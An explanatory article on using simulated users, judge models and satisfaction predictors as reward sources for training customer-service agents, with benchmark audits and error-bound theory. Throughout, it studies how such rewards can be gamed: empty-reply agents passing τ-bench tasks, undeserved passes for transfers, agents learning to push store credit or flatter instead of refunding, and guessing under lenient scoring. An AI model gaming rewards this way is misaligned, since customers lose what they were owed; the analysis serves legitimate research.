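# Simulated users and customer models as reward sources for conversational agents

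## What simulated users are and why agents are trained on them

A conversational agent for customer service is a language model that chats with customers, looks things up in a company's systems and carries out actions such as refunds or rebookings. Developers often improve such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a numerical score determines which kinds of attempt become more likely. The score should reflect whether the customer got help, but companies find that out late or not at all. Developers have therefore turned to simulated users, which are programs, now usually language models, that play the customer. The score then comes from the simulated conversation, or from another model that estimates what a customer would have thought of it.

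### A refund conversation

In an invented example, a customer bought a coffee grinder for $80. It arrived broken, so she sent it back, and she wants the $80 refunded to her credit card. Store credit is no use to her because she doesn't plan to buy from this shop again. She contacts the shop through its chat window, and an agent answers. The agent has her messages, her order record, the shop's written refund policy (which allows a refund to the card) and a few tools, which are functions it can call to look up an order or send a payment. It has no access to her plans beyond what she types. It offers $80 in store credit. She objects once, the agent repeats the offer, and she types "ok, fine" and closes the window.

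The shop now has a transcript that ends politely and a record of $80 in credit. It may send her a survey, which she will probably ignore, since few customers answer them. A few days later she might write again and reach a human employee, or ask her bank to reverse the charge. She might also do nothing and never order again. The shop could notice that only after months, and would struggle to trace her absence to this chat. Whether the company counts the case as a resolution, meaning that it solved the customer's problem, depends on which of these events it looks at and how long it waits, and the case would look solved if the company counted it that same evening.

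### Why a prediction takes the outcome's place

If the shop trained its agent on later outcomes, such as a second contact or a bank dispute, the feedback would arrive days after the reply that caused it. In the meantime, the agent would keep treating other customers the same way. The shop would have no label for customers who neither answer the survey nor write again, and it could not treat their silence as approval because satisfied and lost customers look alike in its records. The outcomes it did observe would also have other causes, such as a slow courier or a cheaper competitor.

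Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so an agent trained on a live channel would give some real customers wrong refunds while it learned. Some training methods also compare several attempts at the same task, but real customers won't repeat the same request many times, and they would remember the earlier attempts. An archive of old chats avoids the harm, but it contains only customers' replies to earlier agents. If the new agent does something different, the archive has no reply to it. Bernard and Balog (2024) argue more generally in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* that a simulated user lets the agent explore conversations that a fixed collection does not cover. They add that simulation takes less time and money than recruiting people, with whom experiments are hard to repeat at scale.

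So developers rely on predictions instead. In the refund case, they have to separately predict what the customer would type next and whether she would leave the chat with her problem solved.

### The same refund as a training exercise

To turn the refund into a practice conversation, a developer writes instructions for a simulated user: she returned a broken grinder, wants $80 back on her card, and does not accept store credit. The agent being trained does not see these instructions. Reinforcement learning treats the agent as a policy, which Bernard and Balog define as a mapping from the state of the dialogue to the agent's next action. A language model's policy assigns probabilities to actions, so after the customer's first message it might offer store credit in seven attempts out of ten and a card refund in the other three. One complete practice conversation is called a rollout. Each rollout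 earns a reward, the number that training pushes the policy to increase. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if the money goes to the card and 0 otherwise, though developers use many other formulas.

Textbooks usually state the aim of reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Bernard and Balog point out that this leaves the user implicit, and they add the user's own policy to the formula because the agent's next situation depends on the user's reply. A policy is therefore optimal only relative to some population of users. For example, if simulated customers give up after one objection and the reward counts closed cases, an agent can earn a high reward by offering store credit twice, and training would not reveal that actual customers go to their bank.

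The reward can come from several sources. After the conversation, a program can check the shop's records to see where the $80 went. A satisfaction predictor, or customer model, reads the transcript and estimates how the customer would rate the conversation or whether her problem was resolved. Developers can fit one to rated past conversations. A judge model is a language model that scores the transcript against a written rubric, with items such as "the agent offered every refund method that the policy allows". The simulated user can also fill in the survey in character.

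A simulated user can therefore do two jobs. It generates the user's turns, and it may also evaluate the agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the two. (The sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics, is the difference between how a policy does with simulated users and how it does with people.) A model that does one job well may not do the other well. Of the 16 models in the paper's main comparison, Claude 3 Haiku gave the ratings closest to people's but scored lowest for communicating like a person.

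Errors in the first job also affect the reward, whoever does the grading. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a case close to the one above, in which a simulated customer accepts a refund in store credit against its own instructions. If the agent then issues the credit, a program that checks the records will fail it because the $80 should have gone to the card, even though the customer agreed to the credit. A satisfaction predictor that reads the transcript will probably score the agent well because the customer said yes. The same error can therefore push the policy in opposite directions, depending on the grader. Such errors were common in the models that Mehri and colleagues tested, which were open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025 with up to 72 billion parameters. Their failure rates on the separate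 parts of their instructions ranged from 10% to 40%.

Even judging only by the turns it produces, what makes a simulated user good is unclear. Bernard and Balog argue that a simulator for training should act as real users do, while one for testing should predict how well an agent will perform with real users. In several of their comparisons, the simulator that behaved more like real users predicted performance less accurately. A simulator for testing also needs to estimate agents' scores accurately, as well as rank them correctly. They imagine two agents that score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. One simulator gives them 0.05 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.15 and 0.25. Both rank the agents correctly, but a company that relied on the first would expect the better agent to score four times as high as it does with real users.

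### From probability tables to prompted language models

Dialogue researchers built simulated users long before language models could play them. In the late 1990s, these simulated users were statistical. The simplest kind used a table of probabilities, estimated from recorded dialogues, for each type of user action after each type of system action. It answered each question plausibly but had no goal that lasted from turn to turn, so a simulated shopper could ask for a refund and then ask for an exchange.

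Agenda-based simulation, which Schatzmann and colleagues described in 2007, added the missing goal. The simulated user keeps a stack of things it still has to say and works through it from the top. For the refund, the stack might begin with the order number, followed by the report of the damage, the request for a card refund and a goodbye. When the agent asks for a postcode, a rule puts "give the postcode" on top. When the agent offers store credit, another rule puts a refusal on top. The request for a card refund stays in the stack until the agent grants it, so the simulated user cannot lose track of its goal. The drawback is that somebody has to write the rules by hand, and in the traditional design a separate component has to turn the coded actions into sentences.

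Neural networks later took over parts of the job, and developers can now do most of it by prompting a large language model. To make a role-playing simulator, the developer describes a customer in a paragraph and tells a general-purpose model to play her. Some groups also train the model on what real people wrote to assistants, which produces a fine-tuned simulator. A role-playing simulator writes fluent, varied text and needs no rules for each new domain. But it usually has no stack, so it must work out from the conversation what it has obtained and what is still outstanding, and it can make the store-credit slip.

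### τ-bench and its audits

Much of the research on these simulators uses τ-bench, a test launched in June 2024 by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It has 165 tasks, 50 for an airline and 115 for an online shop. Each task gives a role-playing simulator a hidden instruction with the customer's goal and constraints. The agent gets a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings. The two converse until the customer is done, and a program then passes or fails the agent by comparing the final state of the database with the expected one. Some tasks also require a particular string, such as a price, in the agent's replies. The simulated user only produces turns and does not grade the agent, so Zhou and colleagues could replace it with 451 real people without changing the rest of the test.

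Grading by database keeps an agent from earning credit for charm alone, but an agent that does nothing can still pass tasks where the right answer is to change nothing. τ-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty replies. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench appeared, passed 35%.

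The expected database states were often wrong. In *SABER* (2025), Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon reviewed every task. In one, the airline's policy allows compensation for a delay only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. The customer wanted to do neither, but the answer key still required a $150 certificate. They estimated that faults in the data capped scores at roughly 70% for the airline tasks and 92% for the retail tasks. They also judged the instructions too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For example, a simulated customer is told to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and only one counts as correct. The agent leaderboard hosted by Princeton University, on its page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and offers the other 26 as a cleaned set.

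When Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys and filled out the instructions, scores on the airline tasks rose from 45.3% to 78.9% for GPT-5, from 51.3% to 72.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 49.3% to 58.5% for Qwen3-Thinking. GPT-5 went from the lowest score of the three to the highest.

Sierra has extended the test twice. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes how τ²-bench, released in June 2025, added a telecom domain in which both the user and the agent can call tools, much as a caller to technical support has to press buttons on their own phone. According to Cuadron and colleagues, τ²-bench left the faulty airline and retail tasks unchanged. The current version is τ³-bench, which τ²-bench's first author, Victor Barres, dates to 18 March 2026. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement lists a banking domain with 698 policy and product documents, voice calls with simulated callers whose patience the tester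 can adjust, and repairs to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, many of them from outside audits. In a related test from September 2026, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues' *τ^τ-Bench*, a coding agent has to build the customer-service agent, which simulated users then try out.

Such a test can give wrong verdicts, which matters if it is used as a source of reward. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts read 112 complete τ²-bench conversations with Kimi K2.6 as the agent, and they disagreed with the official verdict on 11. In eight of these, the agent had completed the task but was marked as failing. For example, one customer wanted to cancel two flights and know the cost of the others. The agent correctly answered $708, but the test's expected answer was $1,628, which included the cancelled flights. (The paper lists this case under retail, though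 it is clearly about an airline.) In the other three, the agent was marked as passing when it should have failed. In one, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without calling the return tool. The database stayed unchanged and no other check required the return, so the benchmark recorded a pass, which would have earned the agent full reward in training.

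## How a simulated conversation is turned into a reward

An undeserved pass does harm in training because training methods learn by comparing conversations. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, the policy attempts the same task several times and each rollout gets a reward. The method then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the rollout was above or below the average of its group:

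advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes replies in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and replies in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely, but limits how far the probabilities can move in one step.

Suppose that four attempts at the refund conversation earn 8, 6, 6 and 4 points, and that in the last one the customer never gets her money. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and training discourages the failed conversation. If the scorer gives that conversation 3 extra points for a warm apology, the rewards become 8, 6, 6 and 7, and the mean rises to 6.75. The failed conversation now has an advantage of +0.30, so training reinforces it. The two conversations that earned 6 points now have advantages of −0.90, so training discourages them although nothing in them has changed.

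If the scorer had given all four rollouts 3 extra points, the mean would have risen by 3 and every advantage would have stayed the same. So a scoring error affects GRPO only when it differs between rollouts. For the same reason, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every rollout gets the same reward. This is a problem for pass-or-fail rewards on hard tasks, where every attempt may get 0.

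Much of the published work on such rewards comes from company laboratories, including those of Baidu, Tencent, Microsoft, Salesforce and Meta. Their papers report experiments on research models, so they do not establish how any company trains the agents it sells. A company's use of simulated customers for testing, as with Sierra's τ-bench, does not establish this either, because developers can test an agent this way without using the scores to train it.

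### Checking the database

In the simplest design, the simulated user only converses, and a program computes the reward from the company's records. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generated more than 20,000 training tasks for this design across eight domains, including retail, healthcare and insurance. A language model first writes a business policy and translates its rules into database constraints, so that the database rejects forbidden changes. Another model fills in starting records close to the limits of the rules, such as a course with only one place left. Two more models then carry out a transaction as client and consultant, and the resulting records become the target.

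The database accepted every step that led to the target, so the target cannot require something the coded rules forbid. Cuadron and colleagues found that τ-bench had this fault, among others. The target could still be wrong if the consultant misunderstood the client.

During training, the simulated user receives the client's goal without the solution. The program measures the distance between two states of the database by counting the rows that appear in one but not in the other, ignoring technical details such as timestamps. The final reward is 1 if the distance to the target is 0, and otherwise it is 0. There is also a reward for each step, based on a progress score:

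progress = 1 − min(current distance, starting distance) ÷ starting distance

The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator so that it is never zero. The reward for each action is the change in progress it causes, or a fixed penalty if the database rejects the action.

For the broken grinder, suppose the target adds two rows, one for $80 to the card and one that closes the return. The starting distance is 2. When the agent sends the money to the card, the distance falls to 1, progress rises from 0 to 0.5, and the action earns 0.5. If the agent then also issues store credit, it adds a row that the target lacks, so the distance goes back to 2 and the action earns −0.5. However, if the agent issues store credit as its first action, the distance would be 3, but the formula caps it at 2, so progress stays at 0. The mistake therefore goes unpenalized at that step, although the final reward will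 still be 0.

Zeng and colleagues use the step rewards to refine GRPO. Standard GRPO gives every turn of a rollout the same advantage, so a successful conversation also reinforces its mistakes. They add any negative step reward to the advantage of the turn that received it. They add no bonus for positive steps, since an action can make progress without being the best one.

An agent built on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, passed 40.7% of τ²-bench before training, 62.7% after imitating about 3,000 successful conversations, and 79.5% after reinforcement learning. But the same model reached 77.5% by imitation alone when trained on the full set of 20,000 conversations. The smaller 8-billion-parameter version did slightly better with imitation alone (72.1% against 71.8%). The database check also helped imitation by selecting which conversations to imitate, but using it as a reward added little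 more. These scores are hard to compare with those of rival systems because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and testing, while many of the rivals were tested with GPT-4.1 as the user.

In the refund case, a database check would not count "ok, fine" as success, because the $80 is not on the card. But it misses anything the database doesn't record, such as a promise that the money will arrive by Friday when it will take three weeks. If the agent should refuse and change nothing, the starting distance is 0, so the progress formula gives full marks whatever the agent does. The final reward would detect a wrong payment but, as in τ-bench, not an agent that never answers. Even with this reward, an agent can learn to coax hints out of the simulated user, as Zeng and colleagues warn.

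### A judge that knows what the customer wanted

A judge model can grade the agent's words as well as its actions. The developer can also give the judge the simulated user's hidden instructions. If these specify that the customer doesn't want store credit, for example, the judge can avoid scoring "ok, fine" as satisfaction when the agent offers credit. This works only in simulation, because nobody has a written statement of what a real customer privately wants.

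The judge also needs the shop's policy and records. If it is given the customer's wishes but not the policy, a correct refusal looks like a failure to help. Without the records, it cannot tell whether the agent made a refund or only claimed to. Zeng and colleagues say they avoid judges because the scores can be noisy and the agent may learn to write convincing conversations without making the right change in the database.

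*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) also uses hidden information, but as detailed feedback instead of a single score. Its simulated user writes a private thought before each message. After the agent replies, a coach model reads the user's private thought and next message, then writes a short note on how the agent could have served the user better. A copy of the agent that has the note calculates how likely it would have been to write each piece of the original reply, and training moves the agent towards those probabilities. For example, if the simulated customer thinks "I'm never shopping here again" but types "ok, fine", the coach can convey the hidden thought in its note.

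The value of such feedback depends on whether the simulated user's private thoughts resemble those of real people. Phan and colleagues trained their simulated user partly on conversations in which real people had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies, which gives the thoughts a better basis than a prompt alone. Coaching improved the agent beyond what it had gained from ordinary task rewards, and did so with all nine simulated users in their tests. Because all nine were simulated, these results don't show whether real customers would notice the improvement.

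### Asking the simulated customer

The simulated user can also supply the reward itself. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent, does this for emotional support, where there is no database to check. Each simulated user has a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each of the agent's replies, the simulated user reasons about how its persona would feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and then writes its next message. The conversation ends when the goal is met, after ten turns, or when the score falls to 0. The reward is the final score divided by 100, so a final score of 70 gives a reward of 0.7.

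Wang and colleagues call these rewards verifiable because each change in the score follows from written reasoning about the persona and the conversation. A developer can read that reasoning, an advantage over a model that only outputs a number. But the same language model produces both the reasoning and the score, and neither is confirmed by any fact outside the conversation. Wang and colleagues do report that the final score correlates strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships.

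Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 500 scenarios, mostly with PPO, an older method that compares results with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average. The best version wrote out its reasoning before each reply. Its average emotion score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. However, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing by default, so the result mainly shows that the agent learned to raise the score when DeepSeek-V3 plays the user. The gain was smaller on everyday small talk, which was not in the training, where the score rose from 37.8 to 62.1.

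Praise became much more common in the agent's replies after training, and in the best version expressions of deep empathy increased about eightfold. Advice stayed rare in every run. On a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy), the best version moved from a negative score to +4.08. Wang and colleagues see this as progress from shallow solutions to real empathy, and that may be right for somebody who wants to be heard. The prompt did tell the agent that it was chatting with a friend and should improve the friend's mood. But the customer with the broken grinder wants $80, and an agent with the same habits could make her feel understood without sending the money.

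Making the simulated user harder to please didn't help. A second version accepted 33.1% of the agent's strategies instead of 52.4% and said less about its feelings and needs. The best type of agent scored 66.4 after training with this version, against 79.2 with the original. When both agents were tested with the stricter user, the one trained with it still scored lower (44.7 against 59.6). Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved user gives too little feedback while the agent is still trying things out. If so, making simulated users more realistic may make it harder for agents to learn from them, since many real customers are also reserved.

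An emotion score can fall even when the customer's words stay polite, which gives it an advantage over a transcript alone. But it measures how the customer feels when the chat ends. A false promise that the refund is on its way could therefore get a high score, because the customer would only be disappointed later. The score could also be low for a correct refusal, since customers tend to dislike refusals however well the agent explains them.

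### Trying out several futures

A clarifying question often looks useless at the moment the agent asks it, since it solves nothing yet. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore score a reply by what happens afterwards. They take the conversation so far, add a candidate reply, and let the agent and a simulated user continue for a few turns. They do this several times, because the user could respond in different ways, and average the scores:

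reward of a reply = average over continuations of (task score − length penalty + judge score)

The task score compares the outcome with a reference solution for the user's hidden goal. For a coding request, it measures whether the program passes its tests. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. The judge model adds between 0 and 1 for qualities such as engagement. The continuations stop after a set number of turns to save money. Wu and colleagues found two turns a good compromise between performance and cost.

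In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply contains a complete program, but it also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other reply asks what the user needs. If the replies are scored immediately on the task alone, both earn 0, because the first is wrong and the second contains no program. A judge that rates only immediate helpfulness scores the first higher. With a look-ahead of two turns, the question scores much higher, because the simulated user answers it and the agent then writes the correct program.

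They trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user, and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. With training on pairs of better and worse replies generated along the way, accuracy on math problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5% and the pass rate on coding problems from 11% to 13%. In document editing, similarity to the target text rose from 35.0 to 36.8, and a judge model's rating of interactivity rose from 62 to 92. The largest gain was in interactivity, which the reward explicitly included, and task performance improved much less.

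Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with 201 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each participant wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three anonymous assistants: the original model, the original model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. They conversed for at least eight turns, rating the interaction every three turns and the document at the end. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. Of those who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model. Ratings of the original model fell in the later turns, while those of CollabLLM rose.

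This is good evidence that training with a simulated user can produce an assistant that people prefer, at least for writing. The evidence is weaker for customer service, where the user has money at stake and may be wrong about what the policy allows. The participants also rated their documents immediately, so the study didn't show whether the personal statements achieved anything. There was some sign that CollabLLM asks too many questions. One participant complained that it asked for information they had already given. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification in 52.8% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16.3% for the original model, but it answered 72.3% of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4%.

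In the refund case, scoring only the first reply would miss the customer's objection and the agent's second offer of store credit. A two-turn look-ahead would include both, but not her call to the bank. The look-ahead score also depends on how realistic the simulated user is, since an unrealistically patient one makes every extra question seem harmless. A correct refusal that takes several turns to explain loses points for length, unless the task score makes up for the loss.

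### Travel bookings and guessing games

Some training environments, called gyms, combine a simulated user with fixed scoring rules. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) built one around a traveler who has preferences but doesn't state them outright. A traveler who wants a direct flight might mention a busy schedule. The traveler reveals a preference when the agent asks about the right subject, or after several turns without progress. *EAU* (2026) uses similar episodes in its experiments. The simulated user reveals its true intent only in answer to a question, so the agent must repeatedly choose between asking and acting.

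UserBench scores the agent's choice for each part of a trip, such as the flight or the hotel. The best option earns 1.0, another option that satisfies every preference earns 0.8, and anything else earns 0. The score for the trip is the average over its parts. In the more lenient of two settings, the agent may propose several options for each part, and only the highest-scoring one counts. If it proposes options worth 1.0 and 0.8 for the flight, and 0, 0.8 and 0 for the hotel, it scores (1.0 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.9. In the stricter setting, only the first option for each part counts, so the same agent scores (1.0 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5.

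The lenient setting, which lets the agent propose several options, rewards guessing. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.329 to 0.710 in this setting, but the share of the traveler's preferences that came out during the conversation fell from 27.3% to 15.1%. Qian and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for each preference it uncovers and penalizing correct answers it reached without asking. A customer-service agent would have the same incentive to guess if its reward counted a conversation as a success whenever one of its suggestions worked.

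*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), later work by much the same group, combines eight gyms for training and testing. They include a version of τ-bench, the travel task, a persuasion task, and a game in which the agent guesses what the user is thinking of. A language model plays the user, and rules set the reward for each turn. The agent trains on five of the gyms with GRPO, so its turn rewards have to be combined into one score for the whole rollout. The simplest way is to add them up. The alternative is to discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point earned on the third turn is worth 0.81 and a point on the sixth turn 0.59.

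When every turn in a rollout got equal credit, Qwen3-8B did better with discounted rewards (averaging 0.565) than with rewards that were added up (0.508). Dividing the credit more finely between turns made less difference. Giving each turn its raw reward made training collapse, because most turns get a reward of 0 even when they help. In the guessing game, for example, a good question narrows down the answer but gets no reward. Zeng and colleagues did benefit from adjusting individual turns, especially with their smaller model. One likely reason is that they only penalized turns where the records showed harm or a broken rule, whereas Qian and colleagues used general formulas to estimate each turn's contribution.

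The trained Qwen3-8B averaged 0.565, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.470. Its whole lead comes from the travel gym, which makes up 471 of the 1,010 test cases. Across the other seven gyms combined, Gemini is slightly ahead (0.58 against 0.56, calculated from the published scores). In the gym based on τ-bench, the closest to customer service, the trained model completed only 18% of the tasks.

Qian and colleagues also replaced the simulated user with real people in two of the games, and their models did better. In the game of guessing what the user has in mind, the 8B model's score rose from 0.56 to 0.78. As the simulated user, GPT-4o had mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints. So a simulated user can also be less helpful than a person, at least in a game that both sides want the agent to win, though a frustrated customer may not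 give such hints.

A gym's rules define success, and in the persuasion task success means that the user's attitude has changed. If a shop scored its agent that way, the agent would earn a full reward for talking a customer into store credit, but would earn one for explaining a correct refusal only if the customer came to agree with it. The τ-bench gym would detect a wrong refund, but like every database check, it would miss advice that turns out to be wrong a week later.

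## What theory says about errors in the simulated user

Reinforcement learning theory describes an agent's surroundings with a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next situation after each action. In a chat, this rule mostly describes how the customer responds. After an offer of store credit, for example, 30% of real customers might accept, 50% object and 20% leave. A simulated user replaces this rule with one that has somewhat different probabilities. In 2002, Kearns and Singh proved the first "simulation lemma", which puts an upper limit on how much an agent's expected reward can change when one rule replaces another.

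### A bound for an agent that stays the same

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a version of this result for conversations. (They work at Fudan University and are not the group behind RLVER.) They consider a fixed policy and a conversation of H turns, numbered from 0 to H − 1. In each turn, the agent writes a reply, the customer answers, and the agent earns a reward of magnitude at most R_max. J_real and J_sim are the expected total rewards with real and simulated customers, respectively.

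The simulated user's error at one point in a conversation is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of every possible answer, given the conversation so far and the agent's reply. The error in turn i, δ_i, is the average of this sum over the conversations that this policy has with real customers. If simulated customers accept the store credit 50% of the time, object 40% of the time and leave 10% of the time, the differences from the real probabilities above are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the error at that point is 0.4. The error ranges from 0 to 2 because probability missing from one answer is added to another and so counts twice.

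The proof follows how the real and simulated conversations drift apart. At the start they are identical. The policy is the same in both, so the agent's replies add no difference of their own, but each answer from the customer can add up to δ_i. By the end of turn i, the two sets of probabilities over whole conversations are therefore at most δ_0 + δ_1 + … + δ_i apart. The expected reward for that turn can differ by at most R_max times this sum. When the rewards of all turns are added up, δ_0 appears H times, because an early error stays in the conversation. δ_1 appears H − 1 times, and the last error appears once:

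|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max × sum of (H − i) × δ_i, for i from 0 to H − 1

With five turns and the same error δ in each, the weights sum to 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15, so the bound is 15δ × R_max. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the agent can earn at most 5 × R_max, so the gap can't be larger than that. The bound is therefore uninformative once δ reaches 1/3. (Wang and colleagues also allow negative rewards, which doubles the largest possible gap and raises this threshold to 2/3.) An error of 1/3 isn't large, since it means the simulated user puts one sixth of the probability on the wrong answers.

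Prompted models can easily exceed this if every difference in wording counts. In *AutoSim* (2026), a paper on simulated users of search systems, a prompted model wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Given one real and one simulated message, a classifier could tell which was which about 88% of the time. That accuracy requires a δ of roughly 1 or more over exact wording (calculated from the reported figure). But "refund pls" and "I would like a refund, please" may lead to the same reply and the same payment. A developer could instead count only kinds of answer, such as accepting or objecting. This is safe only if neither the agent's replies nor the reward depends on the wording.

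The bound is also looser than it has to be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that adding up errors turn by turn eventually counts more than 100% of the probability as wrong. They instead track the overlap between the real and the simulated process. With an error of 1/3, each answer preserves at least five sixths of the overlap, so at least 83%, 69%, 58%, 48% and 40% remains after turns one to five. If each turn is worth up to one point, the gap is at most 0.17 + 0.31 + 0.42 + 0.52 + 0.60, or about 2.0 points out of 5, while the simpler bound is 5. The tighter bound needs the stronger assumption that the error stays below 1/3 after every possible conversation, not only on average.

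Lobel and Parr also show that no smaller bound can hold in general. In their example, the agent receives a reward forever in one environment, while in the other it has a small probability each turn of entering a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. A simulated customer who leaves too readily would have this effect. Many errors in a chat are easier to undo because a real customer can repeat what she wants and correct the conversation, so the actual gap may be much smaller than the bound.

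### Whether the damage grows with the square of the length

If the error is the same in every turn, the weights add up to H(H + 1)/2. Wang and colleagues conclude that simulator errors accumulate quadratically. An upper bound can't show this, because it gives only the most damage the errors could do. The formula also assumes a reward in every turn, so the total the agent can earn also grows with the length of the conversation. The bound grows only about linearly relative to that total.

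Many rewards used in practice are given once, at the end of the conversation, such as after a final check of the shop's database, so they depend only on the complete conversation. Real and simulated conversations differ by at most δ_0 + δ_1 + … + δ_(H−1), so with a constant error δ the gap in reward is at most Hδ × R_max, which grows linearly with H. This applies to Wang and colleagues' own training algorithm, which runs for up to seven rounds and scores only the agent's final output. With seven rounds, the bound from their theorem is 28δ × R_max, while the bound from this direct argument is 7δ × R_max.

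However, linear growth does not make a final reward safer. The table assumes rewards between 0 and R_max and the same error δ in every turn.

| Turns | Reward in every turn: bound, in units of R_max | The same bound as a share of the largest possible total | Single final reward: bound as a share of the largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15δ | 3δ | 5δ |
| 10 | 55δ | 5.5δ | 10δ |
| 20 | 210δ | 10.5δ | 20δ |

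In long conversations, the error bound, as a share of what the agent can earn, is nearly twice as large for a single final reward as for rewards spread across the turns. This is because the final reward arrives when the simulated conversation has drifted furthest from a real one, while many of the other rewards arrive earlier.

Researchers also disagree about how much error accumulation matters in practice. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says some studies keep practice runs in a learned model below about ten steps because errors grow quadratically. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that the main problem may instead be the error in a single step, which is often not small in the sense the theory requires. The classifier result above fits this explanation because it showed a large difference in individual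 messages. If single-step error is the main problem, improving the simulated user's individual answers would help more than shortening conversations.

### When the reward is a prediction too

The bounds so far assume that the reward itself is correct. If a satisfaction predictor supplies it, its errors come on top. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, study agents that choose between machine-learning programs before running them, but their result carries over to conversations with a single final reward between 0 and 1:

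error in the expected reward ≤ min(1, H × ε_sim) + ε_eval

Here ε_sim is the largest share of probability that the simulator misplaces at any step, which is half the error on the 0-to-2 scale above. ε_eval is the predictor's largest error on any finished conversation. With five turns, ε_sim = 0.02 and ε_eval = 0.3, the bound is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. A perfect simulated user would lower the bound only to 0.3.

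In the refund case, a predictor might give 0.9 to the chat that ends with "ok, fine", although the chat's true value is 0 because the customer never gets her money back. The error is 0.9 no matter how realistic the conversation is. If the predictor scores every turn, its errors add up over the conversation, but they do not carry over into later turns as the simulated customer's errors do. A prediction error is therefore less harmful than a simulation error of the same size, but a prediction error of 0.9 could still be more harmful than a small simulation error.

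### What changes once training starts

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about two policies that face the same real customers. Let ε_i be the difference between the two policies' reply probabilities in turn i, measured on the same scale as δ_i and averaged over one policy's conversations. Their real returns differ by at most R_max times the sum of (H − i) × ε_i. The proof is the same as before, except that only the agent's replies cause drift.

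They use this theorem to argue against training on archived chats, because an agent trained that way never practices recovering from its own mistakes. That is a good reason to train the agent on its own conversations, but the theorem doesn't show that training on archives does harm, because the bound covers gains as well as losses, and a policy must differ from the old one to improve on it.

The theorem about simulated users holds for any single policy, but δ is an average over the conversations that this policy has. Training with a simulated user changes the policy, so a developer who measures δ before training can't assume that it will stay the same. Suppose simulated customers behave exactly like real ones except when the agent repeats an offer of store credit. In that case, 90% of simulated customers accept, compared with 30% of real ones. An untrained agent repeats the offer in 2% of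 its conversations, so its acceptance rate in simulation is only 1.2 percentage points too high. If the reward counts acceptance, training can teach the agent to repeat the offer every time, which raises the error to 60 points even though the simulated user hasn't changed.

For trained agents, Lobel and Parr show that the policy that performs best in simulation falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice their bound. The bound is doubled because the simulation may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the selected one. However, this guarantee requires a limit on the error for every policy and after every possible conversation, including ones that no customer has ever had. No finite sample of chats could confirm such a limit for a language model.

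Training the simulated user on real conversations doesn't remove this dependence on the agent. One version of the simulation lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* has an extra term for the distance between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected the data. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, show how the problem arises in a common training method. Developers label each logged conversation after it has ended, for instance as a purchase, and train the simulated user to produce the customer's turns given that label. The label depends partly on what the agent in the logged conversation did.

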